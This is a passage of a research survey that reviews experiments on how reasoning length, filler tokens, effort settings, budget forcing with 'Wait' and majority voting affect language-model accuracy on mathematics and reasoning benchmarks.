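Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, provide stronger evidence that length matters. They gave models 31 instructions, most designed to make the reasoning shorter. Some set a maximum number of words, letters, tokens or steps. Others changed the form of the reasoning by asking for bullet points, numbers only, no spaces, bad grammar or Chinese. They plotted average length against accuracy for each instruction on three sets of mathematics problems.

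Nearly all of the instructions fell close to a single curve, on which accuracy rises quickly with the first tokens and then levels off. The researchers had expected each kind of limit to produce its own curve. They concluded that length affects accuracy far more than the form of the reasoning does. The table gives some of their results for two OpenAI models on MMLU-Pro Math, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

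| Instruction | GPT-4o: tokens | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o mini: tokens | GPT-4o mini: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 9 | 41.8% | 6 | 32.4% |
| Use bullet points | 185 | 75.0% | 128 | 63.0% |
| Do not use proper grammar | 189 | 78.8% | 119 | 61.0% |
| Use only numbers or equations | 221 | 79.4% | 189 | 68.8% |
| Use no spaces or line breaks | 248 | 78.8% | 219 | 66.2% |
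| Abbreviate words | 275 | 74.2% | 259 | 56.6% |
| Be concise | 415 | 80.4% | 418 | 74.8% |
| Think step by step | 585 | 80.8% | 506 | 75.0% |

The overall pattern is clear but has exceptions. When GPT-4o mini abbreviated its words, it used about twice as many tokens as it did with bullet points and scored six points lower. Abbreviating saves letters but not necessarily tokens, because a common word is often a single token while an unusual abbreviation may take several. So the model probably spent more tokens on the same steps or fewer. If only the number of tokens mattered, the extra tokens should have improved accuracy. Writing in abbreviations may also be difficult for a small model, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well with abbreviations as with other short formats. Lee and colleagues note that more instructions fall below the curve for Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model, and on harder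 problems.

### A threshold for each question

The next step was to look at single questions. On one competition problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed with almost every instruction that led to fewer than about 53 tokens and succeeded with almost every instruction that led to more. Only two of the 31 instructions broke the pattern. Lee and colleagues propose that every question has a threshold like this for a given model, which they call its token complexity. If $t$ is the length of the trace and $\tau_i$ is the threshold for question $i$, then

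$$\text{the answer to question } i \text{ is correct if and only if } t \ge \tau_i$$

They estimated each threshold as the length that best separated the right answers from the wrong ones. On average, the rule classified 90% to 97% of answers correctly, depending on the model and the dataset.

Those figures make the rule look more precise than it is. Lee and colleagues fitted each threshold to the same 31 answers they used to test it. Many questions are also easy to classify. If a model answers a question correctly with 28 of the 31 instructions, a threshold low enough to predict success every time is right in 90% of cases. Questions that a model answers correctly about half the time are a better test, but the averages don't show how accurate the rule is on those.

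This design keeps the difficulty of the question constant, which is an important advantage over comparing a model's long answers with its short ones. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o writes more on harder problems under every instruction, even when told to keep to a fixed length, so when the questions differ, a long trace is partly a sign of difficulty. They avoid this problem by comparing 31 attempts at the same question.

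The thresholds also suggest that ordinary reasoning contains a lot of surplus text. On GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 200 tokens per problem when told to think step by step, but its average threshold was about 18. A model that wrote exactly as much as each question needed could in theory reach its best accuracy with roughly a third to an eleventh of the usual tokens, but it would have to know the threshold before starting. Lee and colleagues got closest by having GPT-4o first answer without reasoning, then reason at length only if a perfect checker rejected the answer.

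Under a threshold rule, once a trace is long enough, the answer is correct at any greater length, so overthinking in the stricter sense can't occur. The rule is a reasonable approximation for the traces in this experiment, which averaged at most about 600 tokens, but we can't use it to predict what happens when reasoning models write many thousands.

Theorists define token complexity slightly differently. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), the token complexity of a type of problem is the smallest number of reasoning tokens that would be enough to solve every problem of a given size, using the best possible method in a simplified model of a transformer. Lee and colleagues' threshold instead depends on how a particular trained model writes. On GSM8K, for example, the average threshold was about 18 tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 42 for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, although both models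 solved at least 95% of the problems.

Lee and colleagues add that the curve and the thresholds should hold only for reasonably informative traces. They would not expect 100 tokens of white space to do as well as 100 tokens of working, although the white space should do as well if longer reasoning helped purely by adding computation. Under all of their instructions, the model still tried to solve the problem, and a solution in Chinese or in bullet points can contain the same intermediate results as one in ordinary English. A model can save some tokens by leaving out grammar and explanation, but below a certain length it has to leave out steps. The threshold may therefore be the fewest tokens in which a model can write the steps it needs. If so, length predicts accuracy because it limits how much content fits.

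## Experiments with filler tokens that say nothing about the problem

Filler tokens are the most direct test of the added-computation account because they replace the written reasoning steps but keep the extra token positions. A count from 1 to 300 is the same for every question, so if a model answers more accurately after it, the gain can't come from information about the problem in the count.

### Older models and small ones trained on dots

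According to Pfau and colleagues, tests in 2023 found that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered directly. Those tests couldn't show whether transformers were unable to use filler or had just never learned how. Pfau and colleagues therefore trained a small, four-layer transformer from scratch on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model is given a list of short numbers and has to decide whether the digits of any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, 15, 75 and 20 count because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 5 + 5 + 0 = 10. The model can check every set of three in parallel.

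On lists of 12 numbers, the model scored 100% with dots. Without dots it scored 66%, close to guessing, despite five times as many training steps. On a second puzzle, matching pairs of disguised numbers, the best models scored 78.7% when they answered immediately, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps. Filler can therefore provide most of the benefit of written steps on a task that suits parallel computation.

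The models needed a lot of help to learn this. Half of the training examples for 3SUM had written steps in place of the dots. These steps listed the sums of pairs of numbers, which a model can calculate in any order. When the researchers trained only on dots, accuracy on lists of 14 numbers stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. They also tried written steps that depended on earlier results, as steps in most human reasoning do. In eight of nine training runs, what the model learned from those steps did not carry over to dots.

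In *Think before you speak* (2023), Goyal and colleagues instead trained models with filler from the start, using a special pause token. According to *Reading Between the Dots*, models improved on a range of benchmarks when pause tokens were present during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Results were mixed when the tokens were added only in a later, shorter stage.

### Recent models gain without special training

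Many newer models can use filler without being trained to. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models ten solved mathematics problems as examples and told them to answer a new one in the same format, with a number and no working. After the question, he added either a count such as "1 2 3 … 300", more copies of the question, or nothing. For Anthropic's models, he also started the reply with "Answer:", which left no room for working.

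One set of problems contained 907 mostly easy questions from school mathematics competitions. The other contained computer-generated arithmetic problems with six to eight whole numbers each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers first without the extra text, then with it. The count went up to 300 for the competition problems and 100 for the arithmetic. The question appeared five times for the competition problems and ten times for the arithmetic.

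| Model | Competition, count | Competition, repeats | Arithmetic, count | Arithmetic, repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 → 51.0 | 45.2 → 51.2 | 46.8 → 58.7 | 46.8 → 59.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 → 53.3 | 47.1 → 53.7 | 53.2 → 31.8 | 53.2 → 68.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 → 46.1 | 39.4 → 46.9 | 43.2 → 56.8 | 43.2 → 60.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 → 29.1 | 27.0 → 31.0 | 25.0 → 26.2 | 25.0 → 33.3 |
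| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 → 32.7 | 31.6 → 35.8 | 16.2 → 15.0 | 16.2 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 → 16.9 | 16.6 → 16.5 | 10.5 → 10.3 | 10.5 → 10.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9 → 10.6 | 10.9 → 11.4 | 6.7 → 6.7 | 6.7 → 6.8 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained nothing, which agrees with most of the early results. Opus 4.5 gained about six points on the competition problems from either kind of extra text, far more than chance would produce. But it solved 90.6% of the same problems when Greenblatt allowed it 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, so the count gave only about an eighth of the benefit of written reasoning.

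The written reasoning could be much longer than the count, so this comparison alone is slightly biased against the pure added-computation account. However, counting further did not raise accuracy. Opus 4.5 scored 51.5% when the count went up to 1,000 and 50.2% when it went up to 3,000. If only the amount of computation mattered, accuracy should have kept rising towards 90%. A weaker version of the account is still consistent with these results, because generated tokens also add depth, which filler cannot do.

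Greenblatt tested whether the gain came from the filler tokens or from the prompt's explanation that they would "give you extra space to process the problem". With Opus 4.5 on the competition problems, accuracy was 50.4% when he removed the explanation and 51.1% when he called the numbers distractors. When he promised filler but left it out, accuracy was 45.8%, almost the same as in the baseline without filler. The gain therefore came from the tokens themselves, and the choice of tokens mattered little. Rows of dots gave 50%, and 300 words of "lorem ipsum", meaningless Latin placeholder text, gave 51%.

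Repeating the question worked at least as well as counting, and much better for weaker models such as Qwen3-235B on the competition problems. A repeated question adds no new facts, but it is about the problem, so it isn't strictly filler. It may have a separate benefit because the model processes the start of a question before it has seen the end, while every word in a second copy can draw on the whole question.

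Greenblatt's problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and he points out that filler might help only with the arithmetic. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, by Baherwani and colleagues, covers 13 models and finds that the gain depends on the task. When the filler was a count from 1 to 100, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication but lost 1.8 points on arithmetic, and GLM-5 did not improve significantly on either.

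The largest reported gain, from 61.7% to 91.7% for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is not reliable. The model ignored the instructions and wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of attempts. The researchers discarded those attempts, and the remaining ones were probably on easier problems.

The researchers also tested Opus 4.5 with filler placed before the question. Repeating the word "pause" after a multiplication question raised accuracy from 71.8% to 80.7%, but putting the same words before the question gave only 73.4%. On arithmetic, filler before the question lowered accuracy slightly. We would expect this difference if filler helps by adding computation, because the model can't use information from the question while processing tokens that come before it. The difference is harder to explain if filler helps just by making the prompt longer or stranger.

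Models seem to learn to benefit from filler tokens late in training. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tested saved versions of one open model, OLMo-2 13B, on science questions. Adding 64 line breaks before the answer made the model less accurate until near the end of pretraining. In the version later trained to follow instructions, the line breaks raised accuracy by about one point.

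### When filler lowers accuracy

Adding more filler does not always improve accuracy further. Greenblatt tested counts of different lengths on the generated arithmetic problems with seven models, four of which are shown here.

| Count up to | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No count | 46.8% | 44.0% | 36.8% | 15.8% |
| 30 | 56.5% | 51.2% | 41.3% | 16.0% |
| 100 | 58.7% | 52.2% | 42.5% | 14.3% |
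| 300 | 57.5% | 55.0% | 42.3% | 14.5% |
| 1,000 | 55.5% | 55.0% | 39.2% | 11.0% |

Most of Opus 4.5's gain came from the first 30 numbers. Its later drop from 58.7% to 55.5% could be chance. The percentages are consistent with a set of 600 problems, in which case the model got a net 19 fewer right. In a paired test, that drop would be significant at the 5% level only if fewer than about 95 answers had changed between right and wrong, in either direction. Judging from Greenblatt's p-value, about 120 answers changed when he added the first 100 numbers. If a similar number changed during the later drop, it would be just short of significance.

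Results from the other models make it more likely that the decline is real. Six of the seven did worse with a count to 1,000 than with a count to 100. With the count to 1,000, GPT-4.1 scored 4.8 points lower than with no filler, and on 600 problems a drop that large would be statistically significant regardless of how many problems it got right in both conditions. Opus 4.5 still scored almost nine points higher with the count to 1,000 than with no filler.

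Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell much further, from 53.2% to 31.8%, when the count went only to 100 (p < 10⁻¹⁵). The same model gained 15 points on the same arithmetic when Greenblatt repeated the question, and seven points on the competition problems with a count to 300. Greenblatt doesn't explain the fall. The model may have confused the numbers in the count with those in the problem, but other models did not show such a large drop with the same text. Extra tokens helped or harmed this model depending on their content and the task.

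Very long filler can make a model useless. Jang and colleagues tested models on MMLU, a set of mostly four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, where guessing would score about 25%. They gave the models no worked examples and added blank spaces before the answer.

| Spaces added | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| 512 | 67.5% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
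| 1,024 | 64.4% | 78.7% | 82.0% |
| 2,048 | 32.5% | 78.2% | 45.9% |
| 4,096 | 27.5% | 48.7% | 27.3% |
| 8,192 | 25.7% | 25.1% | 17.2% |

Jang and colleagues think this happens because long runs of filler are rare in training data, so the models never learned to handle them. This seems plausible, since each model's accuracy stays fairly steady and then collapses, as if the input had become too unfamiliar. The models did far more computation with 8,192 spaces than with none, but it didn't help, probably because they could no longer process the question properly.

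Unfamiliar text can also lower accuracy at short lengths. Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-397B on multiplication problems with 17 kinds of filler, giving it about 100 tokens of one kind before each answer. It scored 90.6% with no filler and 1.5 points more with Fibonacci numbers, but almost zero with the names of animals, fruits or colours, because the words led it to abandon the short answer format and write at great length. These low scores are very little evidence about computation, but they show why a test with only one kind of filler can mislead.

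### What models do at the filler positions

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model works on the problem during the filler. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer and colleagues examined the internals of two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which was trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. They chose tasks with a clear intermediate value, such as an atomic number the model must recall before it can add. The table gives accuracy without and with filler. They gave Kimi K2 a slightly easier version of the equations.

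| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter in a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana, in India | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Linked equations | If bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, what is 2 × cad − 29? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

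Dots, counting and the alphabet all worked about equally well. Scrambled numbers or letters helped less, by about ten points on the first task, so the filler needs to be text that doesn't disrupt the model. A later model, Kimi K2.5, could also write the filler itself. In the attempts where it did, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 numbers.

Brauer and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to see what the models were computing. It applies the last step of a forward pass, which produces the token probabilities, to the lists of numbers from earlier layers, and so gives a rough idea of what each list represents. If the task was to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, 74 would tend to appear at the first few dots and 6 at later ones. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the sum then appeared in the last layers, just before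 the answer. When it answered wrongly, the two atomic numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, because the model had recalled both numbers but failed to add them.

A value can be present at the dots without affecting the answer, so the researchers also tested whether it had an effect. They ran DeepSeek V3 on pairs of questions that differed only in the fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 and the atomic number of tungsten plus 93. They then replaced the lists of numbers stored at the dots in the second run with those from the first. With 100 dots, the answer to the first question typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the tokens the model might produce next in the second run. In 13% of pairs, it became the model's answer.

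The effect was strongest at the dots where the value was readable with the logit lens. In the task with two atomic numbers, transplanting all 53 filler positions moved the other question's answer up by 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the first atomic number was readable moved it up by 65, and transplanting the other 41 moved it up by 12. On the linked equations, where the model has to calculate the intermediate value instead of recalling it, a transplant changed the answer in about 35% of pairs, though usually to one that was wrong for both questions.

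This is good evidence that DeepSeek V3 uses filler positions to work on the problem. Most transplants did not replace the answer completely, perhaps because the second question was still in the prompt.

### A single pass spread across the dots

The equations in the table require a series of dependent results: 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129. Dots help even though they can't carry a finished result back to the first layer. Brauer and colleagues compared the logit-lens readings for 500 such problems under three conditions. With no filler, the values appeared one after another at the answer position, in progressively higher layers. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but at different positions along the row. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

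The filler therefore looked more like an ordinary single pass spread over more positions than like written steps with the words removed. This fits the theory, in which dots add width but not depth. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, which is probably enough for a chain of four calculations, but a single position may not have room to keep all the values separate, and dots add room. The comparison comes from average patterns on one task, and Brauer and colleagues caution that it does not prove the two methods are different algorithms.

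### A gain without access to the question

Baherwani and colleagues ran a control that complicates this picture. They gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems followed by a count as filler, and blocked the filler positions from using anything before them, including the question. The filler positions therefore had no information about the problem, so any computation they did would be the same for every question. The answer position could still use both the question and the filler.

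With no worked examples in the prompt, the count raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. With the block in place, accuracy was 60.7%, so almost all of the gain remained. A second set of runs gave 41.8% without filler, 47.2% with it and 48.8% with the block. The size of the gain is uncertain because the starting scores differ so much, but in both sets of runs the gain remained with the block in place. With ten examples in the prompt, counting did not raise accuracy, so blocking it could not show where a gain came from.

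The added-computation account can't explain a gain like this if the added computation has to be work on the question. The researchers suggest that filler may change how the model distributes its attention, or that the change in the answer's position may matter. Either would affect accuracy even if the model did no useful work at the filler positions.

This result does not contradict the transplants, which involved a different model and different tasks. DeepSeek V3 stores results at the dots and uses them, while Qwen3-235B can gain on multiplication without doing so. A rise in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a model has used the extra computation. Jang and colleagues, for instance, found that 64 spaces raised the accuracy of SmolLM2, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 42.7% to 53.0% on science questions. Larger models gained much less, and the researchers infer that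 the spaces make up for a small model's limited capacity. They may be right, and their attention maps for another small model show filler positions drawing on the question and answer options. But they gave SmolLM2 no worked examples and did not block the filler from the question, so a change in how the model handled the prompt could also have produced the gain.

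## Reasoning models given or forced into more thinking time

The evidence that more tokens help is strongest for reasoning models. Unlike filler, which gives a model extra positions but no written steps, their extra tokens contain reasoning that the models learned to write in training.

### Longer reasoning learned in training

In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, with two charts of its accuracy on AIME. One chart in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* plots accuracy against the computation that went into training, and the other against the computation the finished model spent on answering. Accuracy rises smoothly in both. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, however, so each step to the right multiplies the computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* describes the relationship for answering as log-linear, which we can write as

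$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_2 C$$

where $C$ is the computation per answer, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Every doubling adds $b$ points, so going from 10,000 tokens to 20,000 helps only as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The line also has to bend eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. OpenAI labelled the axis as compute and not as tokens, so the chart supports longer reasoning only if o1 spent the extra computation on longer traces, which seems likely.

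DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, with outcome-based rewards and no target length for its reasoning traces. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) reports that the model learned to write longer traces as training went on, and that its accuracy rose with their length.

Longer reasoning may explain only part of this gain, because as training continues, the model writes more and probably also gets better at each reasoning step.

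More recent models have improved with both shorter and longer outputs, so better training can evidently change output length in either direction. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks language models, combines many tests into a score called the Intelligence Index. Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that GPT-6 Astra matched its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this index with about 10% fewer output tokens. On the firm's coding index, it scored two points higher with about a third of the tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. But Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol scored four points higher than GPT-6 Sol while using roughly 10% to 30% more tokens.

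### Effort settings on current models

Comparing effort settings avoids this problem because the model stays the same. The settings change output length more in some models than in others. The table gives the output token counts from *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison*, which shows the results of one drawing task at each setting. The counts include the code that the models write to make the drawing.

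| Setting | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,906 | 2,772 | 2,312 | 1,258 |
| Medium | 2,560 | 3,511 | 2,302 | 2,089 |
| High | 3,671 | 3,454 | 2,486 | 4,098 |
| Extra-high | 6,766 | 8,033 | 9,776 | 7,072 |
| Max | 12,638 | 16,180 | 21,390 | 13,040 |

GPT-6 Astra used almost seven times as many tokens at the max setting as at low. Terra used about the same number at low, medium and high, and Sol used slightly fewer at high than at medium. Each setting was tested with only one drawing, so small differences are probably noise. Still, a study that compares low effort with high effort may vary length much less than readers would expect from the labels.

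GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index seems to rise with each effort level, up to the max setting. Artificial Analysis compares each setting's score with its average cost per task, and reports that every effort level of GPT-6.1 Sol extended the frontier, meaning that no cheaper model reached the same score. A setting that cost more than a lower one without scoring higher could not be on that frontier, so the score must have risen each time the cost did. The price per token is the same at every setting, so a higher cost mostly reflects more tokens.

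Only GPT-6.1 Sol's low and medium settings were on the equivalent frontier for output tokens, because other models could match its higher settings with fewer tokens. This does not mean that GPT-6.1 Sol's own score had stopped rising.

Claude Opus 5 also showed no large drop in performance at its longest thinking setting. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed its max and extra-high settings as the two most intelligent models. The gpt-oss models did better on the medical tests in *Medmarks* at high effort.

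If current models follow o1's logarithmic pattern, the gains should look small relative to the extra tokens. On the drawing task, going from extra-high to max added almost 6,000 tokens to GPT-6 Astra's output, slightly less than doubling it. Under this pattern, the expected gain would be no larger than that from increasing output from 1,900 tokens to about 3,600.

### Budget forcing and the gains in s1

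Developers train effort settings into some models. If a model has no such setting, researchers can lengthen its reasoning with budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced with the model s1. They made s1 by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google reasoning model.

Muennighoff and colleagues raised s1's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7% by repeatedly blocking its end-of-thinking token and adding "Wait". Forcing the model to think even longer brought no further gain. The test has only 30 problems, so s1 went from 15 correct answers to 17, a difference far too small to rule out chance. They also tried other words, and "Wait" generally worked best. If the choice of word matters, the gain does not come from the added computation alone.

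Accuracy rises much more over the full curve for s1, which runs from very short traces to long ones. Wu argues that most of this rise comes from cutting the reasoning off early rather than extending it. He tested s1 at limits from 500 to 8,000 tokens and ran similar tests on DeepSeek-V3 and two ordinary Qwen2.5 models. All four did better with higher limits, including the Qwen models, which had no training on long reasoning traces.

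A low token limit makes a model answer before it has finished reasoning. The Qwen models began to lose correct answers once the limit was about 100 tokens below what they had needed, but s1 could still answer correctly with a third of its original trace, probably because it often reached the answer early and then kept checking. These curves show that stopping too early lowers accuracy, but they can't show that a model would benefit from continuing after it has finished.

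To test this, Wu added "Wait" after complete responses. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024 and how often the first "Wait" left the answer unchanged.

| Model | Original response | One "Wait" | Two "Waits" | Answer unchanged after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
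| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

The last model in the table, the only one built mainly for long reasoning, gained nothing. After the second "Wait", it repeated its previous response word for word more than half the time. The other three gained one to three points. They normally write much shorter solutions, so "Wait" may have made them check work they would otherwise have left unchecked.

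The accuracy of s1 was fairly steady for the first few "Waits", although its results on some problems changed. It solved one problem only with a single "Wait" and another only with two. Accuracy then rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth. Wu illustrates such changes in answers with a model asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. The model first chooses 9.11, changes to the correct answer after one "Wait", and changes back after the next.

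### Forcing small models far past their natural length

The clearest falls in accuracy come from *Does Thinking More always Help?*, in which Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues tested much longer traces. They used three smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means it trained them on that model's output. Two are versions of Qwen with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the third is a version of Llama with 8 billion. The test set was 1,320 problems from GSM8K, the 500 in MATH500 and the 30 in AIME 2024.

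In their first procedure, they varied how many times they added "Wait" and let the trace grow to at most 32,000 tokens. Accuracy rose and then fell for every model on every dataset. The table gives some results for the smallest model.

| Amount of forcing | GSM8K: average tokens | GSM8K: accuracy | MATH500: average tokens | MATH500: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (natural length) | 385 | 82.2% | 2,657 | 83.2% |
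| Moderate | 1,100 | 87.3% | 4,983 | 84.7% |
| Most | 15,980 | 70.3% | 16,109 | 78.3% |

On GSM8K, the number of correct answers rises by about 67, then falls by about 224 from its peak. Both changes are too large to be chance. The rise on MATH500 is only seven or eight problems out of 500, so it could easily be chance.

The model's natural length of 385 tokens is short for a reasoning model, which may be why a little more reasoning helped so much on GSM8K. Accuracy also fell only after the model was forced to reason for much longer. At the longest setting, it wrote about 40 times its natural length on school mathematics problems it mostly got right the first time.

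In one of these problems, Josh buys a house for \$80,000, spends \$50,000 on repairs and increases its value by 150%. The model correctly answered that his profit was \$70,000, both at its natural reasoning length and after about 5,000 tokens. After about 12,000 tokens, it answered that he had lost \$10,000.

Ghosal and colleagues found that a reasoning model's answers to the same question became more varied as they forced it to keep thinking. They use a simple mathematical model to argue that this added variation explains why accuracy first rises and then falls.

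A second procedure kept adding "Wait" until the trace had an exact number of tokens, from 256 to 16,384, and then ended the reasoning. Accuracy again fell as the number grew. But this procedure can stop the model in the middle of a calculation. Asked to simplify √242, the model correctly answered 11√2 with 256 tokens. With 2,048 tokens, the software cut it off just after it had begun to factorise 242 again and had written "2 *", and it answered 2. An error like this comes at least partly from the cutoff rather than the length of the reasoning.

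### How often revision helps

In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) counted how often models changed wrong answers to right ones, and right answers to wrong ones, when forced to think longer. They used 90 AIME problems from three years to test QwQ, three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and LIMO, a model trained on a small set of long reasoning traces.

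In one experiment, researchers removed the final answer from a model's complete solution and added either "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever the model gave a higher probability as the next token. The model then continued until it reached an answer again. After 40 repetitions, the solutions from QwQ and the distilled models were almost three times their original length.

| Model | Accuracy over 40 revisions | Wrong answers kept |
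|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32B | Rises, then fluctuates | 72% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Rises, then fluctuates | 70% |
| LIMO | Rises, then fluctuates | 54% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Falls steadily | 58% |
| QwQ | Falls steadily | 32% |

Revision turned wrong answers into right ones in fewer than 10% of cases for every model. QwQ and the smallest distilled model more often changed right answers to wrong ones, so their accuracy fell. The other three models fixed more answers than they made wrong, but almost all of the benefit came in the first ten or so revisions, and mainly from solutions that were short to begin with. This agrees with the rise on GSM8K, where the model's natural traces were short.

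QwQ kept only 32% of its wrong answers, so it changed them much more often than the larger distilled models did. This didn't help much, possibly because it couldn't tell which answer was better. It rarely reached the right answer, so most of its changes must have been from one wrong answer to another.

Zeng and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tokens the models could use on AIME, without forcing them to continue. Limits below 16,000 tokens clearly lowered accuracy, while higher limits brought little further improvement, especially for QwQ. Wu found the same effect with s1. Giving a model enough tokens to finish helps a lot, but making it continue after it has finished helps little and sometimes lowers accuracy.

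### One long trace or several short ones

A researcher with 16,000 tokens to use on a problem could also have the model make several separate attempts and take the most common answer (a majority vote). Ghosal and colleagues compared the two methods using the same number of tokens. On GSM8K, 16,000 tokens is enough for about 41 attempts at the smallest model's natural length. Compared with a single attempt of natural length, the vote raised accuracy by 10.1 points, while a single trace forced to about 16,000 tokens lowered it by 11.8 points.

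They report that, with a budget of 16,000 tokens, the vote beat their first forcing procedure by around 22% and the exact-length procedure by around 47%. Both forcing procedures add the same word and produce traces of similar length, so length can't explain why the exact-length procedure did so much worse. Cutting the model off in the middle of a calculation is a likely reason.

Zeng and colleagues found large accuracy gains on AIME from voting. Voting between two attempts doesn't improve accuracy, because when two answers differ, neither has a majority. Two-attempt voting accuracy therefore reasonably approximates single-attempt accuracy.

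| Model | Two attempts | Sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32B | 59.8% | 72.9% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 58.9% | 71.8% |
| LIMO | 56.7% | 68.9% |
| QwQ | 41.8% | 51.3% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 24.0% | 40.0% |

With sixteen separate attempts, every model gained at least nine points, including the two that got worse with revision. But sixteen attempts use far more tokens than 40 revisions, so we can't compare these gains directly with those from revision. Zeng and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the same number of tokens for each method and measuring how often at least one of a model's answers was correct. This figure rose much more with separate attempts than with revisions for both R1-Distill-32B and QwQ.

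R1-Distill-32B improved with revision until it had used about 10,000 tokens, while adding a second attempt did not improve voting. A slightly longer trace may therefore be better than voting when the budget allows only one or two attempts.

Muennighoff and colleagues found that s1's longer reasoning did better than a majority vote. But the votes came from the Qwen model they had started with, not from s1, so the result shows the benefit of training s1 as well as that of longer reasoning.

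Voting works well when the model's most common answer is right and its mistakes are scattered. Suppose a model gives the right answer in half of its attempts and spreads the other half over ten different wrong answers. A vote among 41 attempts will almost always be right. Voting can't help with a problem on which the model usually makes the same mistake.

The comparison fits poorly with the idea that accuracy depends simply on the amount of computation. Zeng and colleagues point out that a single long trace needs more computation than several short ones with the same total number of tokens, because attention has to cover a longer text. A long trace also allows a longer series of dependent steps. The forced trace therefore had more total and sequential computation than the vote but was less accurate. However, part of the vote's advantage comes from combining 41 answers rather than from better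 reasoning in any one of them.

### Why forced results may not apply to effort settings

The software adds "Wait", which hints at a mistake, whether the model's answer is right or wrong. At its natural reasoning length, the smallest model in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment had more than four right answers on GSM8K for every wrong one. If the model treats each "Wait" as a sign of an error, it has many more chances to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Its accuracy could therefore fall even if longer reasoning did no harm in itself. The other common phrases, such as "Alternatively" and "But hold on", have the same problem.

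Repeated forcing also puts the model in a situation its training did not cover. The model learned to stop at a certain point, and it has probably seen very few traces in which ten requests to reconsider follow a finished solution. Training may also not have covered the very long rows of blank spaces that made ordinary models collapse.

Experiments with different kinds of training support this explanation. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) took a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, trained it in several ways and forced each version to continue up to eight times. The version trained with STaR, a standard method, got worse throughout. The version trained with the paper's method held up better for six rounds, then dipped at eight. But with a smaller model, all the training methods gave similar results.

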